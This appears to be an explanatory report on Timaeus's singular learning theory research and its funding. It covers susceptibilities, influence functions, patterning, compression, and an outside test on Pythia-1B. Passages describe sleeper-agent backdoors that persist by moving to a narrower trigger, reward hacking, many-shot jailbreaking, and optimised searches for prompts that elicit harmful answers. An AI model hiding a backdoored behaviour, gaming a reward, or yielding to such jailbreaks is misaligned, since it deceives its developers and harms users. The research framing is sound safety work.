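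### Maps of a developing network

A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), by George Wang, Garrett Baker, Andrew Gordon and Murfet, applied susceptibilities throughout training. It used a program to plot tokens on a flat map, with similarly scored tokens close together. Wang and Murfet report in *Patterning* (2026) that the map widened as the induction circuit formed, and that the second principal component explained more of the variance. The map also had an unexpected "fin" of spaces and line breaks that follow long runs of spaces.

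Wang and Murfet tested whether such shapes depend on the training data. When they replaced every run of spaces with a single space and retrained the network, the tokens that had formed the fin scattered. In another version of the data, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin of brackets appeared. The map therefore reflects patterns in the data. Showing that a fin corresponds to a particular computation would take further experiments on the network itself.

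A single map takes about 40 million forward passes, each of which runs the network on one sample. That is almost three times the computation needed to train this small model.

Wang and Murfet also cite a comparison with sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features. Gordon and his colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. Half of the groups matched features that autoencoders had found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This agreement between unrelated methods suggests that both detect real structure. The other half could reflect structure that autoencoders miss, differences between the two models, or noise.

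### Tracing behavior to training examples

When a model misbehaves, its developers may want to know which training examples are responsible. Classical influence functions estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. The estimate is

−g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train

where the two g's are the gradients of the losses on the two examples and H is the Hessian of the training loss. A degenerate solution has directions with zero curvature, so H has no inverse. For large models, the Hessian is also too big to compute directly.

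In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead sample weights near a trained checkpoint, record the losses on a training example and a test example for each draw, and take the negative covariance of the two losses. If the losses rise and fall together, counting the training example more heavily should lower the loss on the test example.

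A model with one weight shows how the two methods are related. If the training loss has curvature *a*, the sampler's draws have variance 1/(nβa + γ), where γ is the strength of the spring that holds them near the trained weight. To leading order, the Bayesian influence is

−g_test · g_train / (nβa + γ)

When the curvature is large compared with γ/nβ, this is the classical formula up to a constant factor. The result stays finite even when the curvature is zero, but its size then depends on the researcher's choice of γ. Users of classical influence functions often add a similar constant to the Hessian to avoid dividing by zero. Near a roughly quadratic minimum, the new method therefore gives much the same answer as the classical method with this correction, but doesn't require computing the Hessian.

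Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the accuracy of state-of-the-art classical influence functions, and that its compute requirements scale better with model size. They say it works for any architecture and for models with billions of parameters. Its efficiency advantage is greatest for narrowly targeted questions, because classical approximations require a lot of computation up front.

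SLT explains why the classical formula fails, but statisticians had already derived the covariance formula for the full posterior. Kreer and colleagues adapted it to a single checkpoint. Their influence function is a special case of a susceptibility, with the loss on a test example in place of φ.

Because the method works on individual checkpoints, researchers can also study how influence changes from one developmental stage to the next, which a score computed only at the end of training would not show. In the small language model, for example, a passage that repeats a rare name should have little effect on how the model predicts other repeated names during the first stage, when it uses only the current token. The passage's influence should grow as the induction heads form.

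### Choosing data to produce a structure

Patterning, which Timaeus also called "writing", uses susceptibilities in reverse. Let dh be a list of small changes to the weights of different data patterns, and let dμ be the resulting changes in the measured properties of the network. To first order, dμ = χ dh, where χ is the matrix of susceptibilities. Researchers choose the dμ they want and solve for dh. Many changes to the data can give the same result, so Wang and Murfet take the smallest one,

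dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The analysis pairs each pattern in the data with a pattern of responses across the network, and each pair has a strength. If the strength is 0.1, one unit of change in the network requires ten units of change in the data. If it is zero, no reweighting of this data will produce the change, at least to first order.

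Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the language model with 3 million weights. The second principal component pairs this circuit with repeated token sequences, so the formula says to change the weight of tokens that score strongly on that component. They trained four networks with each of four weightings:

| Weight of strongly scoring tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads form |
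| 1 (normal training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | The circuit forms earlier and its heads are stronger |
| 4 | The circuit forms earlier, often with three induction heads |

When Wang and Murfet removed the tokens, the network's responses to numbers and word endings changed as a side effect. Normal training gave the lowest loss on the original data.

If training does not reward a network for predicting repeated sequences, the network is unlikely to learn to predict them. It is harder to tell whether using susceptibilities to choose tokens works better than using a simple rule. Baker and colleagues define an induction pattern as a pair of tokens that has already appeared in the text and is not a common pair, and a short program can find such pairs. Wang and Murfet did not compare their weighting with one based on this rule, so their experiment shows that patterning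 can work but not that it is worth the effort.

Scoring the tokens took about 7.7 billion forward passes, or roughly 500 times the computation needed to train the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to improve for larger models, because the computation needed for efficient training grows with the square of model size, while the computation needed to measure one checkpoint grows only in proportion to it. But this assumes a fixed number of scored tokens. If researchers score every token they train on, as in this experiment, the number of tokens also grows with the model and the ratio does not improve. To reduce the computation, Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the scores, or changing the data only during short critical periods.

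### Making one algorithm more likely than another

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment depends more on SLT. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data omit strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, such as "))((". Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly: Nested, which checks the order, and Equal-Count, which only compares the numbers. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, since Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

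Both rules have zero training loss, so the free energy formula favors the one with the lower LLC. Adding examples that raise a rule's LLC should therefore make that rule less likely. Wang and Murfet took three trained networks for each rule and measured how extra weight on each of 1,024 training strings would affect their LLCs. The strings expected to raise the LLC of Nested were mostly "almost nested", correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Many of those expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count were "almost equal", with two extra parentheses of one kind.

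They then replaced part of the original data with thousands of similar strings and trained 100 networks on each version:

| Training data | Measured effect on the LLCs | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Nested rose, and Equal-Count hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Both fell, Nested much more | 0.497 |

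The accuracy moved in the expected direction both times. With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With more almost equal strings, Nested became more common but was by no means certain. The LLC of Equal-Count was predicted to rise in that version but fell, and Nested still gained because its LLC fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a first-order formula.

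The relative LLCs predicted which rule ordinary training would favor, which is useful evidence that the free energy formula applies outside purely Bayesian learning. The calculation used to choose the examples was less reliable, because it predicted the wrong direction of change for one LLC.

The method also needed information that developers may not have. To pick networks that followed each rule, Wang and Murfet tested them on the omitted strings. A developer with those strings and their correct labels could train on them, and Equal-Count would no longer fit the data. Patterning would be more valuable if researchers could find a harmful shortcut without such a test, or in cases where they could test for it but couldn't train on the test examples.

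### From parentheses to alignment

Wang and Murfet hope to use the same idea against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers intended. If the shortcut is simpler than the intended behavior, developers could add data that make the shortcut more complex. Wang and Murfet also propose constraints on a network's structure, such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data".

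That constraint would be hard to use as it stands. A model has to respond to deception in its input to recognize a scam or explain the plot of a thriller. Developers want to prevent the model from deceiving people, so they would need a measurement that distinguishes deceiving from understanding deception. Wang and Murfet call these applications prospective and accept that the link between their measurements and safe behavior needs further study.

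The later work by Wang, Donoway and Murfet on reward models that favor long answers is closer to current practice. Ji and colleagues say the reward model has 9 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the model in the induction experiment. But a preference for length is a known, measurable fault, and developers can try to reduce it with simpler methods, such as balancing the training answers by length. Patterning has to do better than these methods to be worth using.

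### How far a model can be compressed

The principle of minimum description length holds that the best model of a dataset is the one that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded using the model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extended this principle to singular models.

Specifying an acceptable setting of the weights takes fewer bits when such settings fill a larger share of weight space. If they fill 1/1,024 of it, ten bits are enough. With n samples, the sender can tolerate an excess loss of about 1/n, so the description of the model is about λ log n long, which is the complexity term in the free energy.

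Developers often compress models by quantization, which means storing each weight as one of a limited number of values. A less formal version of the argument predicts that a network with d weights needs about

(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight to keep the increase in loss below ε. For an ε of 0.001, a regular model, with λ = d/2, would need about five bits per weight. A model with λ = d/10 would need about one.

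Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship between the LLC and compressibility on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values each weight could take while keeping the increase in loss within 0.5, and compared it with the estimated LLC. Checkpoints with higher LLCs were harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training, with an R² of 0.98.

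The result is weaker than it looks, because both the LLC and the number of values needed rose during training in most of these models. Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they used the training step in place of the LLC, so counting steps would have predicted compressibility nearly as well. A better test would compare models trained for the same number of steps but with different LLCs.

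Urdshals and colleagues fitted the lines to selected checkpoints and left out everything after step 90,000 because training seemed to have become unstable. The tolerance of 0.5 is large, since it allows the probability of the correct next token to fall by about 40 percent on geometric average, although other tolerances gave similar curves. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but they describe the observed line both as a line for bits and as a line for values.

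Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. When the researchers replaced large weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility generally followed the LLC but leveled off late in training for the largest model. When they removed attention heads, the results were too uneven to calculate a limit.

The experiment is still a useful check on the estimator, because quantization does not involve sampling. It also provides LLC curves for models with far more than the 100 million parameters that Hitchcock and Hoogland mention. It does not show that the estimates are accurate. Sampling became unstable at the temperature the theory recommends, so Urdshals and colleagues used a different one, and they say that their estimates depend on that choice. One estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor.

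Developers can test a compression method by compressing the model and measuring the loss. The LLC would be more useful if it gave a limit that no method could beat. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that such limits could help protect models from theft by showing how much information a thief would have to copy to obtain a certain capability. But their theorem shows only that a code of a certain length exists. A security team would need proof that no shorter description could preserve the capability, and an accurate estimate for that capability alone.

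### Searching for prompts that cause bad behavior

Developers test models before release, but they cannot try every prompt. *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, from July 2026, treats the search for prompts that produce undesirable answers as an optimization problem. Given a score for how undesirable an answer is, the task is to find the prompt with the highest expected score.

In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that behave as if they infer, from the text so far, which of many processes is generating it. Their method draws samples from the transformer once to learn which processes it gives high probability, then looks for a prompt that would raise the probability it gives the harmful ones. The search does not require running the transformer again, and the same samples can be reused to search for many kinds of bad behavior.

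They tested the method on transformers trained on two kinds of simple artificial sequence and compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard method that calculates gradients through the network at every step. The new method did much better in some tests, particularly with short prompts on one kind of sequence. In others, the standard method did as well or better.

This tool has a clear use in safety testing, but it provides little support for SLT, because its posterior is over processes that could have produced the text, not over the network's weights, and the search doesn't use the LLC. The method also depends on a property that holds exactly only for an idealized transformer trained on this kind of data, and a commercial assistant may or may not come close enough to having it.

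### An outside test on a billion-parameter model

Most of the work on these tools comes from Timaeus, Resolution and their collaborators, and none of the papers above reports that a frontier developer has used them. Ji and colleagues independently tested the underlying measurements by studying how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, predicts closing brackets in nested sequences. The model gets about 60 percent of them right.

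Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit by intervening on the network, without using SLT. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 components, which are attention heads and the larger processing blocks between them. Some components in the circuit track which brackets are still open. When Ji and colleagues removed the part of these components' output that carries this information, accuracy fell from 61 to 15 percent. Removing random parts of the same size hardly changed it.

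Ji and colleagues then measured the loss landscape around each component at all 154 saved checkpoints. With standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A penalty that pulls samples back toward the trained weights could keep them close only if it was so strong that the samples reflected the penalty alone. The researchers therefore restricted their measurements to a region where the predictions stay almost the same.

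In that region, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. At a representative setting, the main correction beyond curvature was typically about 0.03 percent of the total. The curvature values also showed no gap between directions that matter and directions that don't, so the estimate kept growing as the measurement became finer. Vaintrob had raised a similar objection about trained weight matrices.

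This suggests that in Pythia-1B, the geometry SLT adds to curvature contributes very little close to the trained weights. Simple summaries of curvature had missed most of the stage boundaries in the small regression model, but Ji and colleagues used the full range of curvature values, which contains more information.

The measurements did have some connection to the circuit. During training, changes in a component's total curvature tended to accompany changes in its importance, with a typical rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the correlation between each component's curvature and the average trend in importance across the model was almost as high, at 0.50. Much of the relationship therefore reflects changes that all components share.

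A simpler measurement worked far better. Ji and colleagues changed the strength of a component's output by a few percent and measured the effect on the model's predictions. This effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of removing the component, and total curvature added almost no further information. The correlation is high partly because slightly reducing a component's output is a mild form of removing it. Still, a developer who only wants to know which components matter has little reason to estimate an LLC for each one.

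The usual sampler did detect one event that the local measurements missed. Its estimates changed as the model got better at representing the distance to the last unmatched bracket. Wide-ranging samples may therefore contain useful information about development, though the theory of the LLC, which concerns the immediate neighborhood of a solution, does not explain why.

At the end of training, a more careful local estimate of the LLC ranked the components in roughly the same order as the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in ordinary text, the correlation fell to 0.16. This comparison is less direct because Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for ordinary text, but a developer would need the measurement to work on such text.

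## What the funders paid for and what they got

Timaeus paid for its early research with small grants that never secured its budget more than a few months ahead. The first came through Manifund in August 2023, when the founders had no other funding. Manifund gives experts called regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and lets them choose which projects to support. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) names Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd as the four regrantors behind this grant, with Hubinger giving the most.

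Published accounts put the grant at $142,000, $143,000 or $145,000, and the transactions listed on Hoogland's Manifund page explain the differences. The eight donations, the largest of them $100,000, total $144,650, which Timaeus rounds to $145,000. The five largest total $143,150, almost exactly the sum Manifund credits to its regrantors. The $142,000 in the launch announcement probably leaves out the last donation, of $3,000, since the other seven total $141,650.

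### Why the regrantors took the risk

Richardson gave several reasons for liking the grant, which Manifund had made before Richardson joined. Hardly anyone had applied singular learning theory (SLT) to alignment. The founders had published a detailed argument with a six-month plan, and they had already run the 2023 summit. Richardson thought the strong version of their thesis might well be false but would matter a great deal if true. Hubinger had also mentored Hoogland and so knew more about him than other donors could. Richardson described these views as low-confidence.

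The grant's purpose was to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable, so the regrantors did not have to believe in SLT to make it. In the team's 2023 proposal on Manifund, the founders planned to finish analyzing the toy model of superposition, do the same for induction heads, and look for phase transitions in other networks with known circuits. At each transition they would sort the weights into "state" and "control" variables (roughly, those that change and those that govern the change) and work out what had formed. They also planned a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up AI capabilities.

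In his final report, Hoogland called the project a major success. The team had finished the first two analyses and part of the third, but it still had to sort the weights. He did not mention the capability assessment, although a confidential assessment might not be mentioned publicly.

Richardson concluded that the research had validated the team's central idea about phase transitions. Timaeus itself claimed less in its 2024 proposal, where it reported sharp transitions only in small models. The founders had expected concrete new alignment techniques within two years. The closest match is patterning, which Wang and Murfet published about two and a half years after the proposal and tested on small networks.

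### Money, staff and pay

The next large grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where independent assessors advise a few wealthy donors on which grants to make. For the second half of 2023, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus and $29,400 more through a parallel program called Lightspeed Grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded both. The same round included $20,000 for the organizers of the SLT summit and $50,900 for a project called "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", presumably led by Liam Carroll, who later joined Timaeus.

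By mid-2024 Timaeus had raised about $800,000 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). The 2023 grants from Manifund and SFF account for about $600,000 of this.

| Date | Staff | Funding | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 4 | Initial budget of $145,000 | Not stated |
| February 2024 | 6 | Enough until October 2024 | "Well below standard rates" |
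| Mid-2024 | 6.5 full-time equivalents | Enough until 1 January 2025 | About $120,000 to $157,000 a year per full-time post in the proposed budget |
| February 2025 | 8, with plans for up to 12 | About $2.5 million for 2025 | Not stated |
| January 2026 | Hiring engineers and scientists | Posts depended on grants of 6 to 12 months | $50 to $100 an hour |

The mid-2024 pay figures are the requested budget divided by the number of posts, so they may include taxes and other employment costs. The requested budget was lower per post for the founders and support staff than for the researchers and research assistants.

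The budget grew most in early 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two January grants totaling $1,557,000, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The accounts are compatible if Manifund's $1.5 million is the January total and the $2 million was a separate grant.

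Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) later support depended on Timaeus raising money elsewhere. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000 for Timaeus, of which $70,000 was a direct grant and $206,000 was money Tallinn would pay only to match other donations. For 2026, SFF lists $369,000 from Tallinn, up to $316,000 more in matching funds, and $144,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures. These are recommendations, and Timaeus merged into Resolution that year, so it may not have received all of the money.

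If Manifund's figures are right, these grants and a second one from Manifund in 2024 add up to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million. The total depends on how much matching money Timaeus claimed and whether it received the 2026 grants. It leaves out grants from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose size Hoogland does not give, and any that SFF made in 2024. Most of the total came from Tallinn and the foundation that Moskovitz co-founded.

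Timaeus could not offer secure jobs even with a budget in the millions. In January 2026, it advertised for engineers and scientists on hourly contracts based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000, plus about 30 percent in place of health insurance and paid leave. It hoped to keep successful contractors longer but could not promise to until it had more funding. Two years earlier, Timaeus had warned that it would eventually lose excellent researchers because of low pay. By 2026 the pay was more competitive, but Timaeus was still asking researchers to commit to a long research program on contracts of a year or less.

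### What the partners supplied

Some of the research that established Timaeus's reputation began before the organization existed. Timaeus noted in its first progress report that two of its early papers were mostly or entirely complete before the launch. These were evidently Lau and colleagues' paper on the estimator and Chen and colleagues' paper on the toy model, since they are the only two from 2023.

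The University of Melbourne was the most important partner. Daniel Murfet's group supplied the theory. All four early papers had at least one author from Melbourne, and the statistician Susan Wei was an author of three. Timaeus supplied engineers and research assistants, who built the software and ran the larger experiments. It also published a free Python package, with documentation and introductory notebooks, so that other researchers could use the methods.

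Collaborators at the University of Amsterdam helped organize the four-day workshop on SLT in September 2023. The Oxford conference in November brought together academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan for a week. Timaeus was trying to recruit mathematicians to the subject, so the meetings had a purpose beyond producing papers, but none of the four early papers has an author from Amsterdam.

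The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit in Sydney that advises companies and the Australian government on AI, jointly funded the projects in its partnership with Timaeus and contributed its experience with policy. Carroll worked for both organizations. The partnership's first project was to measure how easily further training can undo a model's safety training, using open models with about 7 billion parameters.

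AISI funded Timaeus and also worked with it on two research projects. In one, called "singular psychometrics", they studied whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorized a test from one that could solve similar problems in general. In the other, they studied how far a thief could compress a stolen model.

Murfet left academia in early 2025 to become Timaeus's director of research. This helped relieve the shortage of senior researchers that Timaeus had described a year earlier. It also put the person who had proposed the research program in charge of the scientists testing it.

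### How independent were the checks?

Timaeus worked closely with Melbourne, so the partnership was not an outside check on the theory. Murfet was the senior author of many of the papers that tested his own research program. This is normal in science, since the people who propose a theory usually have the most reason to test it first. But when Timaeus announced in early 2025 that it had validated SLT within deep learning, most of its evidence came from people who already thought the theory was promising.

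Peer review provided some outside scrutiny. The paper on the estimator appeared at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper on attention heads as a spotlight, and the paper on developmental stages won a workshop prize. Reviewers assess whether a method is sound and a result is interesting, but they rarely repeat the experiments. Acceptance is therefore better evidence that the papers are competent than that SLT explains how large models learn.

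The early donors also had ties to Timaeus. Hubinger and Adam Gleave, who supported the second Manifund proposal, both advised it. Austin Chen, who approved the second grant on Manifund's behalf, explained that Manifund accepts such conflicts as long as regrantors disclose them. Richardson sees such personal knowledge as an advantage of regranting. It can help a donor judge whether a team is capable, but it is much less useful for judging whether the team's theory is correct.

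SFF's assessors were more varied, and their 2025 recommendations suggest that they disagreed about Timaeus. Three assessors in a group called the Freedom Track accounted for $195,000 of the $276,000, and six in the main group for $80,000. An assessor that SFF simulated by averaging everyone's priorities accounted for only $1,000. The amounts reflect how Timaeus compared with all the other applicants, so an assessor who recommended little had not necessarily examined SLT and rejected it. Still, Timaeus seems to have owed this funding to a few enthusiasts rather than a broad consensus. SFF designed its process to favor projects that at least one assessor is excited about.

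The most independent evidence came from people who did not depend on Timaeus's success. Skalse and Vaintrob publicly criticized the theory, and Ji and colleagues tested its measurements against a circuit they had found by other means. Gleave also credited Timaeus with popularizing the study of networks throughout training, and noted that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group, had begun similar work. This shows that the developmental approach had influence, but other groups can adopt it without adopting SLT.

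### The projects proposed in 2024

In mid-2024 Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to spend over eight months. Most of it, $500,000, was for staff, and $55,000 was for computing. Donors gave $80,680, 12 percent of the request, nearly all of it in two donations of $50,000 and $30,000. This was less than the $100,000 that Timaeus needed to finish projects that already had some funding.

The money was meant for four new projects. A fifth, with the Gradient Institute, had recently started. In August 2026, Hoogland wrote a final report on the four.

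| Project | Planned submission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias and deceptive alignment | May 2025 | Became part of other research |
| Detecting backdoors | May 2025 | Not built |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | January or February 2025 | Not done |
| An evaluation based on understanding | September 2025 | Started but never published |
| Reversibility of safety training (with the Gradient Institute) | January or February 2025 | Not covered in Hoogland's report |

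The project on simplicity bias began with an experiment on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues. They had trained a language model to have a backdoor, meaning that it misbehaved whenever its input contained a certain trigger. When they tried to train this behavior away, the model learned to respond to a more specific trigger instead. They suspected that training tends to make the simplest change that fits the new examples, and hiding a behavior may be simpler than removing it. Timaeus planned to study this with the free energy formula and refined local learning coefficients (LLCs). According to Hoogland, the conceptual side of the project became *You Are What You Eat*, and the applied side continues in research on patterning. He reports no measurements on a model with a backdoor.

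For the second project, Timaeus expected a model with a backdoor to process slightly different kinds of input in unexpectedly different ways, which the data-refined LLC might reveal. Timaeus never built a backdoor detector based on this idea. Hoogland says someone else independently succeeded at a similar project using the Bayesian influence function, a closely related tool. If so, the idea was good and Timaeus's research helped make the result possible, but the donors' money did not pay for it.

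Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers until the model follows the pattern. Timaeus wanted to test whether the model switches from one algorithm to another as the prompt grows, much as the regression transformers switched from ridge regression to memorization during training. Hoogland says the team did not do this project, although it studied related questions in its work on searching for harmful prompts.

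In its fourth and most ambitious project, Timaeus wanted to develop an evaluation that measures how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves. Developers usually evaluate only the answers, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Timaeus planned to demonstrate the evaluation on simple cases of deliberately built-in deception. It narrowed the project to singular psychometrics and worked on this with AISI. In early 2025, Hoogland expected to finish by the end of March.

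The team never published it. Meanwhile, other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas, including item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and question difficulty together. Hoogland judged that the project had therefore lost much of its value. Some of what remained went into the AISI-funded paper on compression by Urdshals and colleagues.

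Timaeus completed none of the four projects as proposed, though it turned parts of two into published research. Donors who wanted a backdoor detector or a new kind of evaluation did not get one.

### The targets for 2025

Timaeus had much more money when it set its next goals. In its review of 2024, published in February 2025, it promised to finish singular psychometrics and the research on model theft by April. It never published the psychometrics work. The research on model theft became the compression paper, which appeared in October without the firm limit that a security team would need.

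The research on susceptibilities went better. Timaeus had promised follow-up work on attention heads and expected new techniques for discovering circuits that year. Baker and colleagues published the method in 2025, though they tested it only on a small model.

Timaeus also planned to apply its methods to models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. The largest Pythia model that Urdshals and colleagues measured had 6.9 billion. In the January 2026 job advertisement, Timaeus described scaling susceptibilities to models with up to 20 billion parameters as current research, and said an engineer's future tasks would include experiments on models with around 100 billion. It may have made more progress internally than it published, but the advertisement suggests that Timaeus was still some way from its original target.

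Timaeus promised theoretical papers within months that would precisely relate data, geometry and algorithms in several simple kinds of model. In the best case, it expected to read program features such as recursion and error correction directly from the loss landscape. The Turing machine experiments that Snikkers and colleagues published in September 2026 are a step in this direction, but only for very simple programs.

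The most important target was to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within six to twelve months. That deadline passed in February 2026. Timaeus came closest to a practical improvement with its research on reward models, which appeared seven months later, after the merger, and concerned a model much smaller than a frontier model.

### Missing money and changed plans

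Hoogland gives two reasons for the outcome of the 2024 proposal: Timaeus did not get full funding, and its priorities changed during the research. The dates help distinguish between them.

Lack of money convincingly explains what happened in the second half of 2024. Timaeus had enough to last until January, and the new grant did not cover even the partly funded projects. The work on many-shot jailbreaking was most directly affected, because it was due at the beginning of 2025 and would have needed staff before the large grants arrived.

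A lack of money is a poor explanation for what happened afterward. The January 2025 grants alone were more than twice what Timaeus had requested on Manifund, and they were for general operating expenses, so the team could have spent them on a backdoor detector or many-shot jailbreaking. It chose instead to work on susceptibilities, which it was already developing, and it may have been right to prefer them to a plan based on older tools.

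Not publishing singular psychometrics was also a matter of judgment, since the project had a government partner and came first in the team's plans.

Funding tied to a specific subject also influenced Timaeus's work. The 2024 proposal did not include a project on the limits of compression. The subject became a priority once AISI was a partner, and the project was one of the few in 2025 that led to a paper close to the original plan. AISI had a practical reason to care about model theft, so its involvement may have made the research more useful. But an organization that depends on short grants will tend to finish the projects that particular funders want.

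### What the record can show about a single bet

Manifund judges its first grant by the money that followed. It attributes 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million grant to Timaeus, compares this $32 million with about $600,000 raised in 2023, and calculates a 53-fold return. On this basis, its own $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million. Manifund presents the 20 percent as a conservative guess, and the calculated return is directly proportional to it.

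The calculation supports the modest claim that the grant helped Timaeus get started. Hoogland says it let the team start months earlier and showed other funders who was backing it, though Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found money elsewhere. But the return is a flawed measure of success because it counts a later donor's spending as a benefit. Resolution's grant is a cost that will be worthwhile only if the research makes AI safer. Manifund (2026) also uses the figure to raise money for its next round of regranting, so it has an interest in reporting a high one.

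The broken promises are weak evidence in the other direction. Researchers often abandon plans when they find something better, and a team that completed every project in a two-year-old proposal might be learning too little. Hoogland attributes none of the changes to a failure of SLT.

When Timaeus gave up a project, it usually turned to another use of the same sampling methods, such as compression, influence functions or patterning. SLT suggested plenty of things to try, but the staff had also spent years building these tools and had good reason to look for problems that suited them. The steady supply of projects therefore does not show that SLT was the best research direction. Timaeus changed its applications several times, but before the merger it never had to decide whether to give up the theory itself.

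SFF gave Timaeus general support, and Good Ventures paid its operating expenses. This funding let researchers follow their own judgment but did not specify any result that would end it. Only the first grant came with a clear question, whether developmental interpretability was viable, and the team answered it in its own final report.

Timaeus was a fairly cheap way to explore one theory. Its identifiable grants over almost three years totaled about 3 percent of what Resolution received at once. But there is no similar organization built on another theory to compare it with, so nobody can say whether the money would have achieved more elsewhere.

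The singular psychometrics project could have provided better evidence than any of the funding figures. Hoogland asked whether the LLC can distinguish a model that has memorized a benchmark from one that generalizes. A positive or negative answer would have been an equally informative test of the theory on a practical problem. He has explained why the project lost its value to Timaeus, but not what the measurements showed.
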